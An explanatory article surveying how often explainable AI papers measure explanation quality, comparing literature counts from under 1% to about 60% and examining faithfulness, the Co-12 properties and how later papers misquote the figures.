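# How often explainable AI papers measure the quality of their explanations

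## What it means to evaluate an explanation, and how a share is counted

Explainable AI (XAI), which many researchers also call interpretability, is research on presenting a machine learning model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. A typical paper introduces a method for producing explanations and shows a few examples that look sensible. An explanation can look sensible without being good, and several groups have surveyed the literature to find out how many papers measure explanation quality.

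Surveys of explainable AI papers put the share that evaluate their explanations anywhere from under 1% to about 60%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found a study with human participants in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found a quantitative evaluation in 58% of 312 conference papers. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 617 papers and found that 56% claimed to test whether their explanations match the model being explained, while 11% included a study with users. These figures can all be right, because the surveys differ in what they count as an evaluation and in the denominator, the set of papers over which the share is computed.

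### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a seabird "Laysan albatross". A researcher could explain that label with a heatmap, a concept or a sentence.

The heatmap is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much that pixel influenced the output. Here, the area around the beak might be highlighted. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, which scores every part of the input for its influence. For a model that classifies text, the parts would be words.

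A concept-based explanation uses attributes that people have names for, such as "hooked beak". Many experiments take their concepts from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. The concept list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes "hooked seabird beak" and "striped breast". Some models have concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts are present and then computes the species from those predictions alone. Other methods look for concepts inside a model that has already been trained.

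A written explanation might read, "This is a Laysan albatross because it has a hooked beak and a white belly." In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach (2016) built a system that writes such sentences. They distinguished introspection, which describes how the model reached its output (they give the example of high activation of a filter inside the network), from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the output. Their system writes justifications. Written explanations also include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

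The form of an explanation affects which measurements are easy. A researcher can blank out the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and see whether the classifier changes its answer, or compare a predicted concept with a label. It is less obvious how to test an explanation written as a sentence.

### Examples, measurements and user studies

Anecdotal evidence is a few selected examples used as the only support for a method, such as six photographs of albatrosses with the beak highlighted in each.

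Quantitative evaluation means measuring the quality of the explanations numerically. Classifier accuracy does not count, because a paper can report that its model identifies 85% of birds correctly without giving any evidence about the quality of its heatmaps. Nauta and colleagues therefore ignored accuracy and running time when they looked for evaluations.

In a user study, people see explanations and the researcher records their judgements or their performance at a task. These studies vary widely in what they can establish. Suh and colleagues came across many that asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses a more demanding design, in which participants study images together with the model's outputs and the explanations, then try to predict the model's outputs themselves. The usefulness of the explanation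 is their accuracy divided by that of a baseline group. In a hypothetical study where participants reached 75% and the baseline group 60%, usefulness would be 1.25.

Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the baseline. In an experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. They were right 73% of the time unaided and 82% when shown the model's predicted label without an explanation. If people given both the label and an explanation were right 80% of the time, they would do better than the unaided group, but the explanation would not have helped.

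Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a widely used classification of evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Their example is doctors making diagnoses. For the bird classifier it would be ornithologists identifying birds for a survey. They add that a good baseline is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task.
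- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, often with lay participants. People may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, a quantity that stands in for explanation quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses.

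Evaluations lower on this list cost less but give less direct evidence. User studies usually produce numbers, so the same paper can count as both "quantitative evaluation" and "user study" in one survey.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Users can rate two explanations equally highly even when only one of them describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Nauta and colleagues call these correctness and coherence in their Co-12 scheme of twelve explanation properties. For example, a text generator that explains a classifier's decisions, but learns from sentences written by people, will produce the sort of sentence people write about albatrosses. Nothing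 in its training ties that sentence to what the classifier computed.

The reverse case causes more confusion. Suppose that almost every albatross in the training photographs sits on open water, and the classifier has learned to recognise the water. A faithful heatmap will then highlight the water and not the bird. A reader may well blame the heatmap, but it accurately shows what a flawed model is doing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a bird classifier to make the same point. The model may be sound or flawed and the explanation faithful or unfaithful, and a reader cannot tell which of these four combinations applies by looking at the heatmap. Even a sensible-looking heatmap that highlights the bird's head could come from an unfaithful method applied to a flawed model.

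Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not be asked to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against using task performance to measure faithfulness, and illustrate this with a thought experiment about a text classifier. Its "explanation" highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The argument seems correct, but studies of task performance can still be worthwhile, because the purpose of the explanation may be to help people make decisions.

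Measuring faithfulness by computation has its own difficulty, since nobody has a record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare with. Researchers test consequences instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests back to three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently therefore fails.
2. A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then barely change when the photograph barely changes.
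3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This licenses the test of blanking out pixels.

All three are open to doubt. If the classifier responds to the hooked beak only in combination with a white head, the contributions are not independent, and removing one region at a time measures them inaccurately. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because conclusions drawn from different proxies can vary across tasks and models.

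The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is separate from the counting categories. For example, a researcher might compute how much the heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the beak. This evaluation is quantitative, but it is evidence of plausibility because it measures agreement with human expectations. A high share of papers with quantitative evaluations therefore does not imply a high share with evidence of faithfulness.

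### What examples and scores can establish

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue against relying on selected examples. A claim about a method covers many models, inputs and settings, and nobody can inspect enough pictures to check it. Authors also tend to print the clearest cases, whether or not they mean to. Readers can see what they expect in an ambiguous image, as in a Rorschach test, and a striking graphic can make them feel they understand whether or not it is accurate.

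Leavitt and Morcos's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a network's learned parameters with random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information about the network. A map that highlights an albatross's outline looks like a good explanation because people notice edges. The controlled comparison exposed a fault that no number of such pictures would have revealed. Leavitt and Morcos still accept examples and treat intuition as a source of hypotheses, but they object when researchers don't go on to test those hypotheses.

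Numbers can also mislead, and the usual reply is that researchers should validate a computed proxy with people before using it in place of human evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Leavitt and Morcos likewise ask for controlled experiments with human subjects.

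Later experiments partly support the reply. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people classify images. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, the maps made human-AI teams less accurate than the AI alone, and automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the teams' performance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes a human study in which faithfulness scores poorly predicted usefulness to people, with a negative correlation on two datasets.

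Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied counterfactual explanations, which state what small change to an input would have changed the output. They compared 167 participants' ratings of 85 explanations with seven standard automated metrics, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original input. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and using more metrics together did not reliably predict the ratings any better. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect large effects but not small ones. Participants rated understandability, plausibility and satisfaction, which are matters of perception, so the result counts against using these metrics as a substitute for users' opinions. It leaves open whether a metric designed for faithfulness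 actually measures faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating each metric as a hypothesis. They say that before relying on a metric, researchers should show that better scores go with better human performance on a specific task. They want researchers to measure that performance, not whether people find an explanation satisfying or faithful. This looks like the most workable position, but it only ties a metric to usefulness, and showing that an explanation is true of the model requires separate evidence.

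### How a survey arrives at a percentage

A survey begins with a choice of venues and years. Nauta and colleagues chose twelve computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, while Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a database that covers journals, conferences and preprints. The next step is a keyword search. Nauta and colleagues searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" and found 606 papers. Searching abstracts finds more papers, including some that mention explainability only in passing.

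Surveyors then exclude papers outside their scope, which changes the denominator of any share they report. Nauta and colleagues removed workshop papers and tutorials, which left 494 papers, and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. They based their percentages on only the 312 that introduced a method.

A survey then needs a rule for what counts as evaluation. Suh and colleagues did not count a comparison with human-labelled data, which Nauta and colleagues accept as quantitative evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues recorded what papers claim to have done, without judging whether the work was sound. The share is the number of papers that meet the rule divided by the total number surveyed.

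A hypothetical keyword search that returns 100 papers shows how the counting rule affects the share. Under a broad rule, the surveyor looks only at the papers that introduce an explanation method and counts those that measure explanation quality, with or without human participants. Under a strict rule, the surveyor looks at all 100 papers and counts only those that tested explanations on people.

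| Papers in the invented set | Number | Counted by the broad rule | Counted by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce no explanation method | 20 | outside the denominator | 0 |
| Selected examples only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed score, no people | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| User study only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Computed score and user study | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Share | 100 | 48 of 80 = 60% | 12 of 100 = 12% |

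Both rules are defensible. The broad one measures how often inventors of methods check their work at all, and the strict one measures how much of the literature rests on evidence from people. Most of the gap in this example comes from the definition of evaluation, because the strict definition applied to the 80 method papers still gives 15%, while the broad definition applied to all 100 gives 48%. How surveyors search for evaluations can also widen the gap. If only 3 of the 12 papers with user studies mention participants in the title or abstract, and the surveyor opens only those, the strict rule yields 3%.

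## The count of 2014–2020 conference papers, and the counts before it

Before Nauta and colleagues published their count of 312 conference papers in 2022, at least three surveys had reported what share of explainable AI papers evaluate their explanations. The shares were 5%, 21% and 68%, but they do not form a trend because each survey covered a different kind of system and used its own counting rule.

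### Three early counts

The 5% figure comes from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a general survey of the field that drew on 381 papers. Five percent of 381 is about 19 papers, and later authors disagree about what those papers did. Nauta and colleagues say the papers evaluated an interpretable machine learning method and quantified its relevance. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, says the papers explicitly focused on evaluating XAI methods in more depth.

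A paper that introduces a new kind of heatmap and spends one page testing it fits Nauta and colleagues' description but probably not Stefanowski's, since evaluation is not its focus. If Stefanowski's reading is right, the 5% measures how many researchers study evaluation itself and is poor evidence of how often inventors test their own methods.

The 21% comes from a review with a clearer rule for which papers to include. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, studied advice-giving systems, such as software that recommends films or helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. In August 2016 they searched four publishers' databases, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. They required explanations aimed at the system's end users, which ruled out visualisations made for data scientists. They also dropped papers whose authors claimed that a system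 could provide explanations but did not describe how.

Of the 217 papers, 101 proposed a technique for generating explanations and 89 described a tool with an explanation facility. Nunes and Jannach asked whether each of these 190 papers evaluated the explanations it proposed. They accepted any form of evaluation except a toy example, meaning a simple scenario that illustrates the method, and they rejected toy examples even when the authors had called them case studies. Only 40 papers passed. The result depends heavily on the decade and on whether the paper was mainly about explanation:

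| Papers with an evaluation | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010–2016 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 0 of 15 | 5 of 23 | 11 of 22 | 19 of 41 | 35 of 101 (35%) |
| Tools | 0 of 17 | 3 of 39 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 15 | 5 of 89 (6%) |
| Both | 0 of 32 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 56 (36%) | 40 of 190 (21%) |

Nunes and Jannach suggest that computer scientists probably expected less evaluation in the 1980s and 1990s. They also point out that some authors mainly contributed something other than explanations, such as a recommendation algorithm, and evaluated only that. The methods in their set also differ greatly from the deep networks that later surveys cover. About two thirds of the decision methods they recorded were knowledge-based (mostly hand-written rules), and about a quarter used machine learning.

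User studies made up just over half of the evaluations they found. Another 12 used custom measurements, such as the fraction of a user's preferences that the explanation mentions. Three measured only computational efficiency, which is unrelated to the quality of an explanation.

The 68% comes from *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 about robots and software agents that explain their actions. The review excluded research on interpreting machine learning models. Of the papers it covered, 59% had a user study, 9% had an algorithmic evaluation using measures the researchers had devised for their own problem, and 32% had no evaluation.

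The high share of user studies is not surprising given which papers Anjomshoae and colleagues included. They kept only those in which the agent deliberately communicates its explanation, for example through a text message, a diagram or coloured lights, and most came from fields such as human-robot interaction, where experiments with people are normal. They still complained that most of the papers either lacked an evaluation or tested users in relatively simple scenarios.

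These surveys contain little information about how researchers who explain modern machine learning models check their work. Nauta and colleagues designed their count to answer that question.

### Which papers entered the count

Nauta and colleagues picked twelve prominent conferences. Two cover AI in general (AAAI and IJCAI), three cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two cover computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), one covers language processing (ACL), and four cover the web, data mining and search (WWW, ICDM, KDD and SIGIR). The list includes no conference on human-computer interaction, so the count leaves out a community that regularly runs user studies.

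In May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and kept 361 of the 606 results. They left out 49 of these when computing percentages because those papers only applied or evaluated existing methods, and a paper written to compare explanation methods will contain an evaluation almost by definition. Even if all 49 had contained a quantitative evaluation, including them would have raised the share of papers with one only from 58% to about 64%.

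Nauta and colleagues searched by title, so their search misses a paper that presents a new saliency map if the title mentions only "saliency" or "attribution" and none of their search terms. The vocabulary also changed over the period. The set contains only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that researchers may not yet have been using the terms "interpretability" and "explainable AI". Nobody knows whether authors who avoid these words evaluate their explanations more or less often than those who use them.

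### What counted as an evaluation

For each paper, the reviewers first decided whether anecdotal evidence was the only support for the explanations. If there was other evidence, they described each evaluation, recorded whether it was quantitative or qualitative, and noted which property of the explanation it measured. For user studies, they also recorded whether the participants were domain experts in a real application or lay people doing simplified tasks.

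Besides accuracy and running time, they ignored the use of explanations to investigate a model, such as finding out whether it is biased or overfitted. They also ignored anything that appeared only in an appendix or supplementary material. A more generous reviewer might have accepted both.

Investigations are excluded because they use explanations without evaluating them. For example, a researcher might use heatmaps to show that a bird classifier relies on water in the background. The researcher has learned something about the classifier but has taken the heatmaps at face value.

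Ignoring appendices probably lowers somewhat the share of papers counted as measuring explanation quality. Conferences limit the length of the main text, so authors often move extra experiments to the appendix. A paper with faithfulness tests in its appendix and only example pictures in the main text would count as purely anecdotal.

The exclusion of accuracy has an exception for explanations that make predictions themselves. For example, a short list of rules for identifying birds can be both the explanation and the classifier. For such explanations, Nauta and colleagues list predictive performance on labelled data among the quantitative evaluation methods, and they cite about 20 papers as examples. A paper whose rule list identifies 85% of birds correctly could therefore count toward the 58% on accuracy alone, while a paper that uses a heatmap to explain an equally accurate neural network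 could not.

### The results

The percentages are out of the 312 papers that introduce a method. The paper counts below are calculated from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

| Evidence in the paper | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Only anecdotal evidence | 33% | 103 |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% | 181 |
| User study | 22% | 69 |
| User study with domain experts | 5% | 16 |

Nauta and colleagues report that 23% of the papers with a user study involved experts, the kind of people who were supposed to use the explanations. That is about 5% of all 312 papers on new explanation methods.

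The rows overlap. Because 33% of the papers have only anecdotal evidence, at most 67% can have a quantitative evaluation or a user study. But 58% have a quantitative evaluation and 22% have a user study, which adds up to 80%, so at least 13% and at most 22% of the papers have both. Between 36% and 45% therefore have a quantitative evaluation and no user study.

About 9% of the papers, or 28, neither included a quantitative evaluation nor relied only on anecdotal evidence. Nauta and colleagues don't list them. Qualitative user studies, such as interviews, would fit in this group. Papers that support their claims with mathematical theory might also fit, and Nauta and colleagues mention such theory as one reason authors skip measurements. But they don't state how many papers did this, or whether they counted such papers in the 9% or in the 33%.

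The 312 papers are all the papers at twelve chosen conferences that matched the search. For those conferences, the 58% figure has no sampling error, only possible mistakes in reading and coding. If the papers were instead a random sample of a larger literature, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 312), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52.5% to 63.5%. For explainable AI as a whole, the choice of conferences probably matters more than that margin of 5.5 points either way.

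### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues argue that a paper cannot simply establish that its explanations are "interpretable", because an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. They collected the qualities that earlier authors had asked for and merged those that differed only in name, which left twelve. These are called the "Co-12" because all their names begin with "Co".

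The scheme groups the properties by what an explanation contains, how it presents that content, and how it relates to the user. The examples in the table are simplified versions of tests that Nauta and colleagues catalogued.

| Property | What it means | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | |
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | Remove the pixels marked as important and record how the output changes |
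| Completeness | The explanation covers much of what the model does | Count how often a rule list and the model give the same answer |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare the explanations of two models that always give the same outputs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Alter a photograph slightly and compare the two heatmaps |
| Contrastivity | The explanation shows why the model gave this output and not another | Compare the heatmap for "albatross" with the heatmap for "gull" |
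| Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation make sense to people | Check whether a "beak" feature responds to beaks consistently |
| **Presentation** | | |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Count the rules or highlighted words |
| Composition | The format makes the explanation clear | Measure how closely generated sentences resemble real ones |
| Confidence | The explanation gives accurate information about certainty | Compare stated confidence with actual accuracy |
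| **User** | | |
| Context | The explanation suits the user's needs | Estimate how hard it would be to act on its advice |
| Coherence | The explanation agrees with what people know or believe | Measure the overlap between a heatmap and a box that a person drew |
| Controllability | The user can correct or interact with the explanation | Measure how much user feedback improves the explanation |

Completeness has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes. The extreme case would be printing every mathematical operation in the network. Output-completeness is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A simple model trained to imitate a complex one can have high output-completeness even if its inner workings are entirely different.

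Some properties conflict. Listing every operation a model performs would make an explanation complete but far too long, so researchers have to balance completeness against compactness. They also disagree about whether more of a property is always better. For example, an explanation could state how likely it is to be true, but critics point out that people are bad at estimating probabilities.

Because of these conflicts, Nauta and colleagues do not combine the properties into one score. They recommend that researchers choose several tests that together cover as many properties as possible. One test can reflect more than one property. For example, a researcher can remove the pixels a heatmap marks as most important, one by one, until the classifier changes its answer. The number of pixels removed depends on the heatmap's correctness and is also a measure of compactness.

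The scheme helps interpret the 58% because it separates kinds of measurement that the figure combines. But it classifies tests by what researchers intended to measure, so placing a test under correctness does not show that the test works.

### How many papers tested faithfulness

A paper counts toward the 58% if it measures any one of the twelve properties. Counting the rules in a rule list is enough, although this does not show whether the list matches the model.

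Nauta and colleagues found that most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured one or two properties. About 40% of these papers (73) measured exactly one, often coherence. Overall, the papers measured coherence and output-completeness most often, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity.

Output-completeness is closer to faithfulness than coherence is, but a high score can still be misleading. Suppose a researcher trains a small decision tree to imitate a bird classifier, and the two agree on 95% of photographs. The tree uses hooked beaks to identify the birds, while the classifier uses open water. If nearly all the birds with hooked beaks in the photographs are sitting on water, the two will agree, but the tree will give the wrong reason for almost every answer.

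Nauta and colleagues do not state what share of the 312 papers tested correctness, but their catalogue of evaluation methods allows a rough estimate. It covers all 361 papers and cites those that used each method. About 65 different papers, or 18% of the 361, appear under the six tests of correctness. Even if all of them introduced a new method, they would be only 21% of the 312.

The estimate depends on which tests count as measuring faithfulness. Some of the tests that Nauta and colleagues classify under output-completeness closely resemble the correctness tests. In one, the researcher gives the model only the part of the input that the explanation highlights and checks that the output stays the same. Another does the opposite, removing the highlighted part, and a third compares the explanation's output with the model's. Adding the papers that used any of these three tests brings the total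 to roughly a quarter of the 361 papers.

So the 58% is more than twice the share of papers that offered measured evidence of faithfulness, even on the broader definition. The 56% from Moshkovitz and colleagues is not comparable, because it covers later papers and is based on those papers' own claims.

### Whether evaluation became more common

Nauta and colleagues also looked at each year separately, leaving out 2014 and 2015 because they had so few papers. From 2016 to 2020 the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%. The number of papers that only apply or evaluate existing methods (49 in total) also grew substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation practice is maturing.

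That seems right for computed measures, although the changing mix of conferences may explain part of the rise. NeurIPS contributed the most papers, with large jumps in 2018 and 2020, and the number from AAAI also grew. If authors at these two conferences measured explanation quality more often than authors elsewhere, the overall share would rise even with no change in either group's rate.

Nauta and colleagues compare their 58% with the 5% from Adadi and Berrada's earlier survey and the 21% from Nunes and Jannach's, and take the difference as a sign that evaluation has become more extensive. They caution that their choice of venues may have influenced the result, but they give this possibility too little weight.

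The 21% is an average over four decades that includes 32 papers from the 1980s, none with an evaluation, and 89 tools whose developers often had other priorities. Technique papers published since 2010 are the closest match to conference papers that introduce an explanation method. Nunes and Jannach found an evaluation in 19 of these 41 papers, or 46%. That is 12 points below the 58%, while the 21% is 37 points below it. With only 41 papers, the margin of error on the 46% is about 15 points either way.

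Even this comparison is imperfect, because Nunes and Jannach counted any evaluation beyond a toy example, while the 58% includes only papers with a quantitative evaluation. If the later count included everything beyond anecdotal evidence, its share could be as high as 67%. That would suggest a real increase, though a much smaller one than the headline figures imply. But Anjomshoae and colleagues had already found some evaluation in 68% of papers about agents and robots, so a comparison with their survey would have shown no increase. The shares within 2016–2020 are better evidence of change, because the conferences and the coding rule stayed the same.

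### Differences between explanation types and conferences

Nauta and colleagues sorted the papers into 14 types of explanation, including heatmaps, prototypes (a category that includes concepts) and text, and found that feature importance was the most common. But their article gives no evaluation shares by explanation type, and none for the three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) alone. The overall share of 58% could therefore hide large differences. Heatmaps might come with measurements most of the time and written explanations hardly ever, or the three conferences might differ from the rest.

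Nauta and colleagues put their labels for the 312 papers on a public website. Qazi, Bhutto and colleagues built it as students at the University of Twente, after Nauta asked for a site where researchers could explore the papers and contribute new ones (*DMB Interactive Literature Website*, 2022). The project description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in its directory of open-source projects, calls the 312 papers the initial set and invites the community to extend it. Anyone who computes shares from the site therefore has to separate the original papers from later additions.

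The catalogue of evaluation methods gives some indirect information about explanation types, because Nauta and colleagues name the types that researchers mainly used each test on. Feature importance is listed under all six tests of correctness, heatmaps under five, text under none, and prototypes under one, in which the researcher builds artificial data so that the right reasoning is known in advance.

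Researchers measured written explanations in other ways, including tests of length, realism and agreement with an expected explanation, and some tests of output-completeness. This pattern suggests that in 2014–2020 an author with a heatmap could choose from several established tests of correctness, while an author with a written explanation would probably have had to invent one. It does not establish how many papers of each type contained an evaluation.

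### Models that are supposed to need no evaluation

Some authors justify not measuring their explanations by saying that their model is inherently interpretable, meaning that its design makes its reasoning visible. Nauta and colleagues found this argument in several papers but do not report how many.

The defence has some merit. A small decision tree, for example, might check whether a bird has a hooked beak, then whether it has a white belly, and then name the species. The tree is both the model and the explanation. There is no separate heatmap or sentence that could misdescribe it, so a test of faithfulness would only compare the tree with itself. Nauta and colleagues accept a version of this point, treating a white-box model, one whose full workings are open to inspection, as reasoning-complete by definition.

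But people can't always understand a model they can inspect. Zachary Lipton, whom Nauta and colleagues cite in reply, notes that even a white-box model might stop being interpretable once it grows beyond the limits of human cognition. A tree with 2,000 branches is as faithful an explanation of itself as a tree with five, but a person who wants to know which features generally separate albatrosses from gulls will learn very little from the larger one. Researchers can study whether a particular tree is small enough to understand by measuring its size and by testing people who use it.

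The features a model uses can also make it hard to understand. A decision tree with three branches is easy to read if it splits on beaks and bellies, but it explains very little if it splits on whether the 47th output of a neural network exceeds 0.3. In Co-12 terms, the second tree is compact but has a covariate complexity problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg object more broadly, suggesting that researchers should hold inherently interpretable methods to the same standards as post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, and evaluate both in similar ways. This seems excessive for a five-branch tree, at least for faithfulness, but it is much more convincing for models whose workings are only partly visible.

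The survey's category of built-in interpretability is broad enough to include many of those. It contains white-box models and also neural networks with an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the input a weight during the computation. The rest of the network also processes the input, and the final answer may hardly depend on these weights. An author who presents the weights as an explanation therefore can't assume they are faithful just because they are part of the model.

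Researchers can check whether a model's weights explain its output by shuffling or randomising them and seeing whether the output changes. If it stays the same, the weights did not explain it. The claim that a model is "interpretable by design" therefore needs testing for most neural networks. If a model is simple enough to read in full, the claim is a good reason to skip faithfulness tests, but not other tests.

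### How later papers quote the figures

Several later papers repeat these figures without stating the conditions under which they hold. The clearest error is in *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), a review of studies with users. It cites Nauta and colleagues as finding that 22% of the research had a user study and 23% had an evaluation with domain experts. Both cannot be true, since an evaluation with domain experts is a kind of user study. The 23% is a share of the 22%, so about 5% of the research had an evaluation with domain experts.

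The same review changes the results of Anjomshoae and colleagues. It describes the 59% with a user study as having "only an informal user study" and the 9% as thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics, which makes the 9% seem the most rigorous. In their section on evaluation, Anjomshoae and colleagues describe the 59% simply as user studies and the 9% as using measures that researchers devised for their own explanation problems. They suggest that researchers may have chosen these measures because they lacked the time or the participants for a user study.

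It also gives the 5% from Adadi and Berrada as the share of studies with an empirical evaluation. The review uses "empirical" for methods from psychology and human-computer interaction, as opposed to mathematical metrics. A reader would conclude that 5% of papers involved users, which matches neither of the other descriptions of that figure.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) make a less obvious mistake in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They argue that researchers in medical AI can choose whichever heatmap method makes a model look most stable, and in support they write that one in three XAI studies rely exclusively on anecdotal evaluation. That figure covers only papers that introduced a method at twelve computer science conferences up to 2020, so it is not an estimate for XAI studies in general, let alone for medical imaging in 2026.

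Stefanowski cites the 5% of 381 papers as evidence that researchers still evaluate too little, but doesn't name the surveyors or mention that the survey appeared in 2018. Nauta and colleagues make a smaller mistake by dating the papers in Nunes and Jannach's set to 1990–2017. The set begins in the 1980s, and the search took place in August 2016. None of the 32 papers from the 1980s includes an evaluation, so leaving them out would raise the figure from 21% to 25%.

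## The count of papers that test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues read every paper in their set and found a user study in 22% of those that introduced an explanation method. Suh and colleagues found one in 0.7% of 18,254 explainable AI papers, but they read only the 253 whose title or abstract contained certain phrases about testing with people.

### How the search worked

Suh and colleagues spent three months developing their Scopus query with a librarian, Nora Smith. Whether a paper used human evaluators "should be an easy question to answer", Smith told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, "but it gets messy real fast".

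The first part of the query finds papers on explainable AI. The title or abstract must contain either "XAI" or a word beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" close to "AI", "machine learning" or a similar term. The second part finds mentions of testing with people. A word for a person ("human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user") must come before a word for a test ("experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview"), with at most one word between them. Both searches exclude reviews and papers that are not in English.

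| Step | Papers | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Match the explainable AI terms | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also match the terms for testing with people | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the explanations on people | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people with a background in explainable AI scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, including reviews of the field and philosophical arguments about explainability. A paper passed if it included any human experiment to test its method.

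The laboratory's news item puts the final count at 126. Suh and colleagues give 128 in their published abstract and tables, so 126 is probably a slip. The share rounds to 0.7% with either count.

### What the 0.7% assumes

Dividing 128 by 18,254 treats the 18,001 papers that failed the second search as papers without a user study. Suh and colleagues did not review those papers by hand, and some of them surely contain one. Authors may describe a small user study only in the body of a paper, or mention it in the abstract in words that the query does not cover. The query's list of testing words omits "study", so it misses the most ordinary description of all:

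| Phrase in an abstract (invented examples) | Does the query find it? |
|---|---|
| "a human evaluation of the heatmaps" | Yes |
| "we collected user feedback" | Yes |
| "a user study with 40 participants" | No |
| "we tested the heatmaps on 40 birdwatchers" | No |
| "doctors predicted the model's output more accurately" | No |

Reviewers who did search for "user study" found more papers in a shorter period. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found 220 papers from January 2012 to July 2022, even after excluding studies with five or fewer participants. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. If all 607 were in Suh and colleagues' set, they would make up 3.3% of it.

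That comparison is rough because some of the 607 may fall outside the set, and others may study how people react to existing methods rather than test a new one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, and only about half of them used the study to evaluate a technical innovation.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) provides a better check because it examined more of the papers it retrieved. It screened 1,655 abstracts, scanned 885 full texts and kept 73 papers with user studies, or 4.4% of those screened. It excluded image data, robots, chatbots and any study without a comparison condition, so this share may be too low. However, its search required a word such as "trust" or "understandable" in the abstract, which may have favoured papers with user studies. Good search terms were also hard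 to find, because "users" was too restrictive and "evaluation" too broad. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* found no consistent vocabulary to search with and relied partly on following references from paper to paper.

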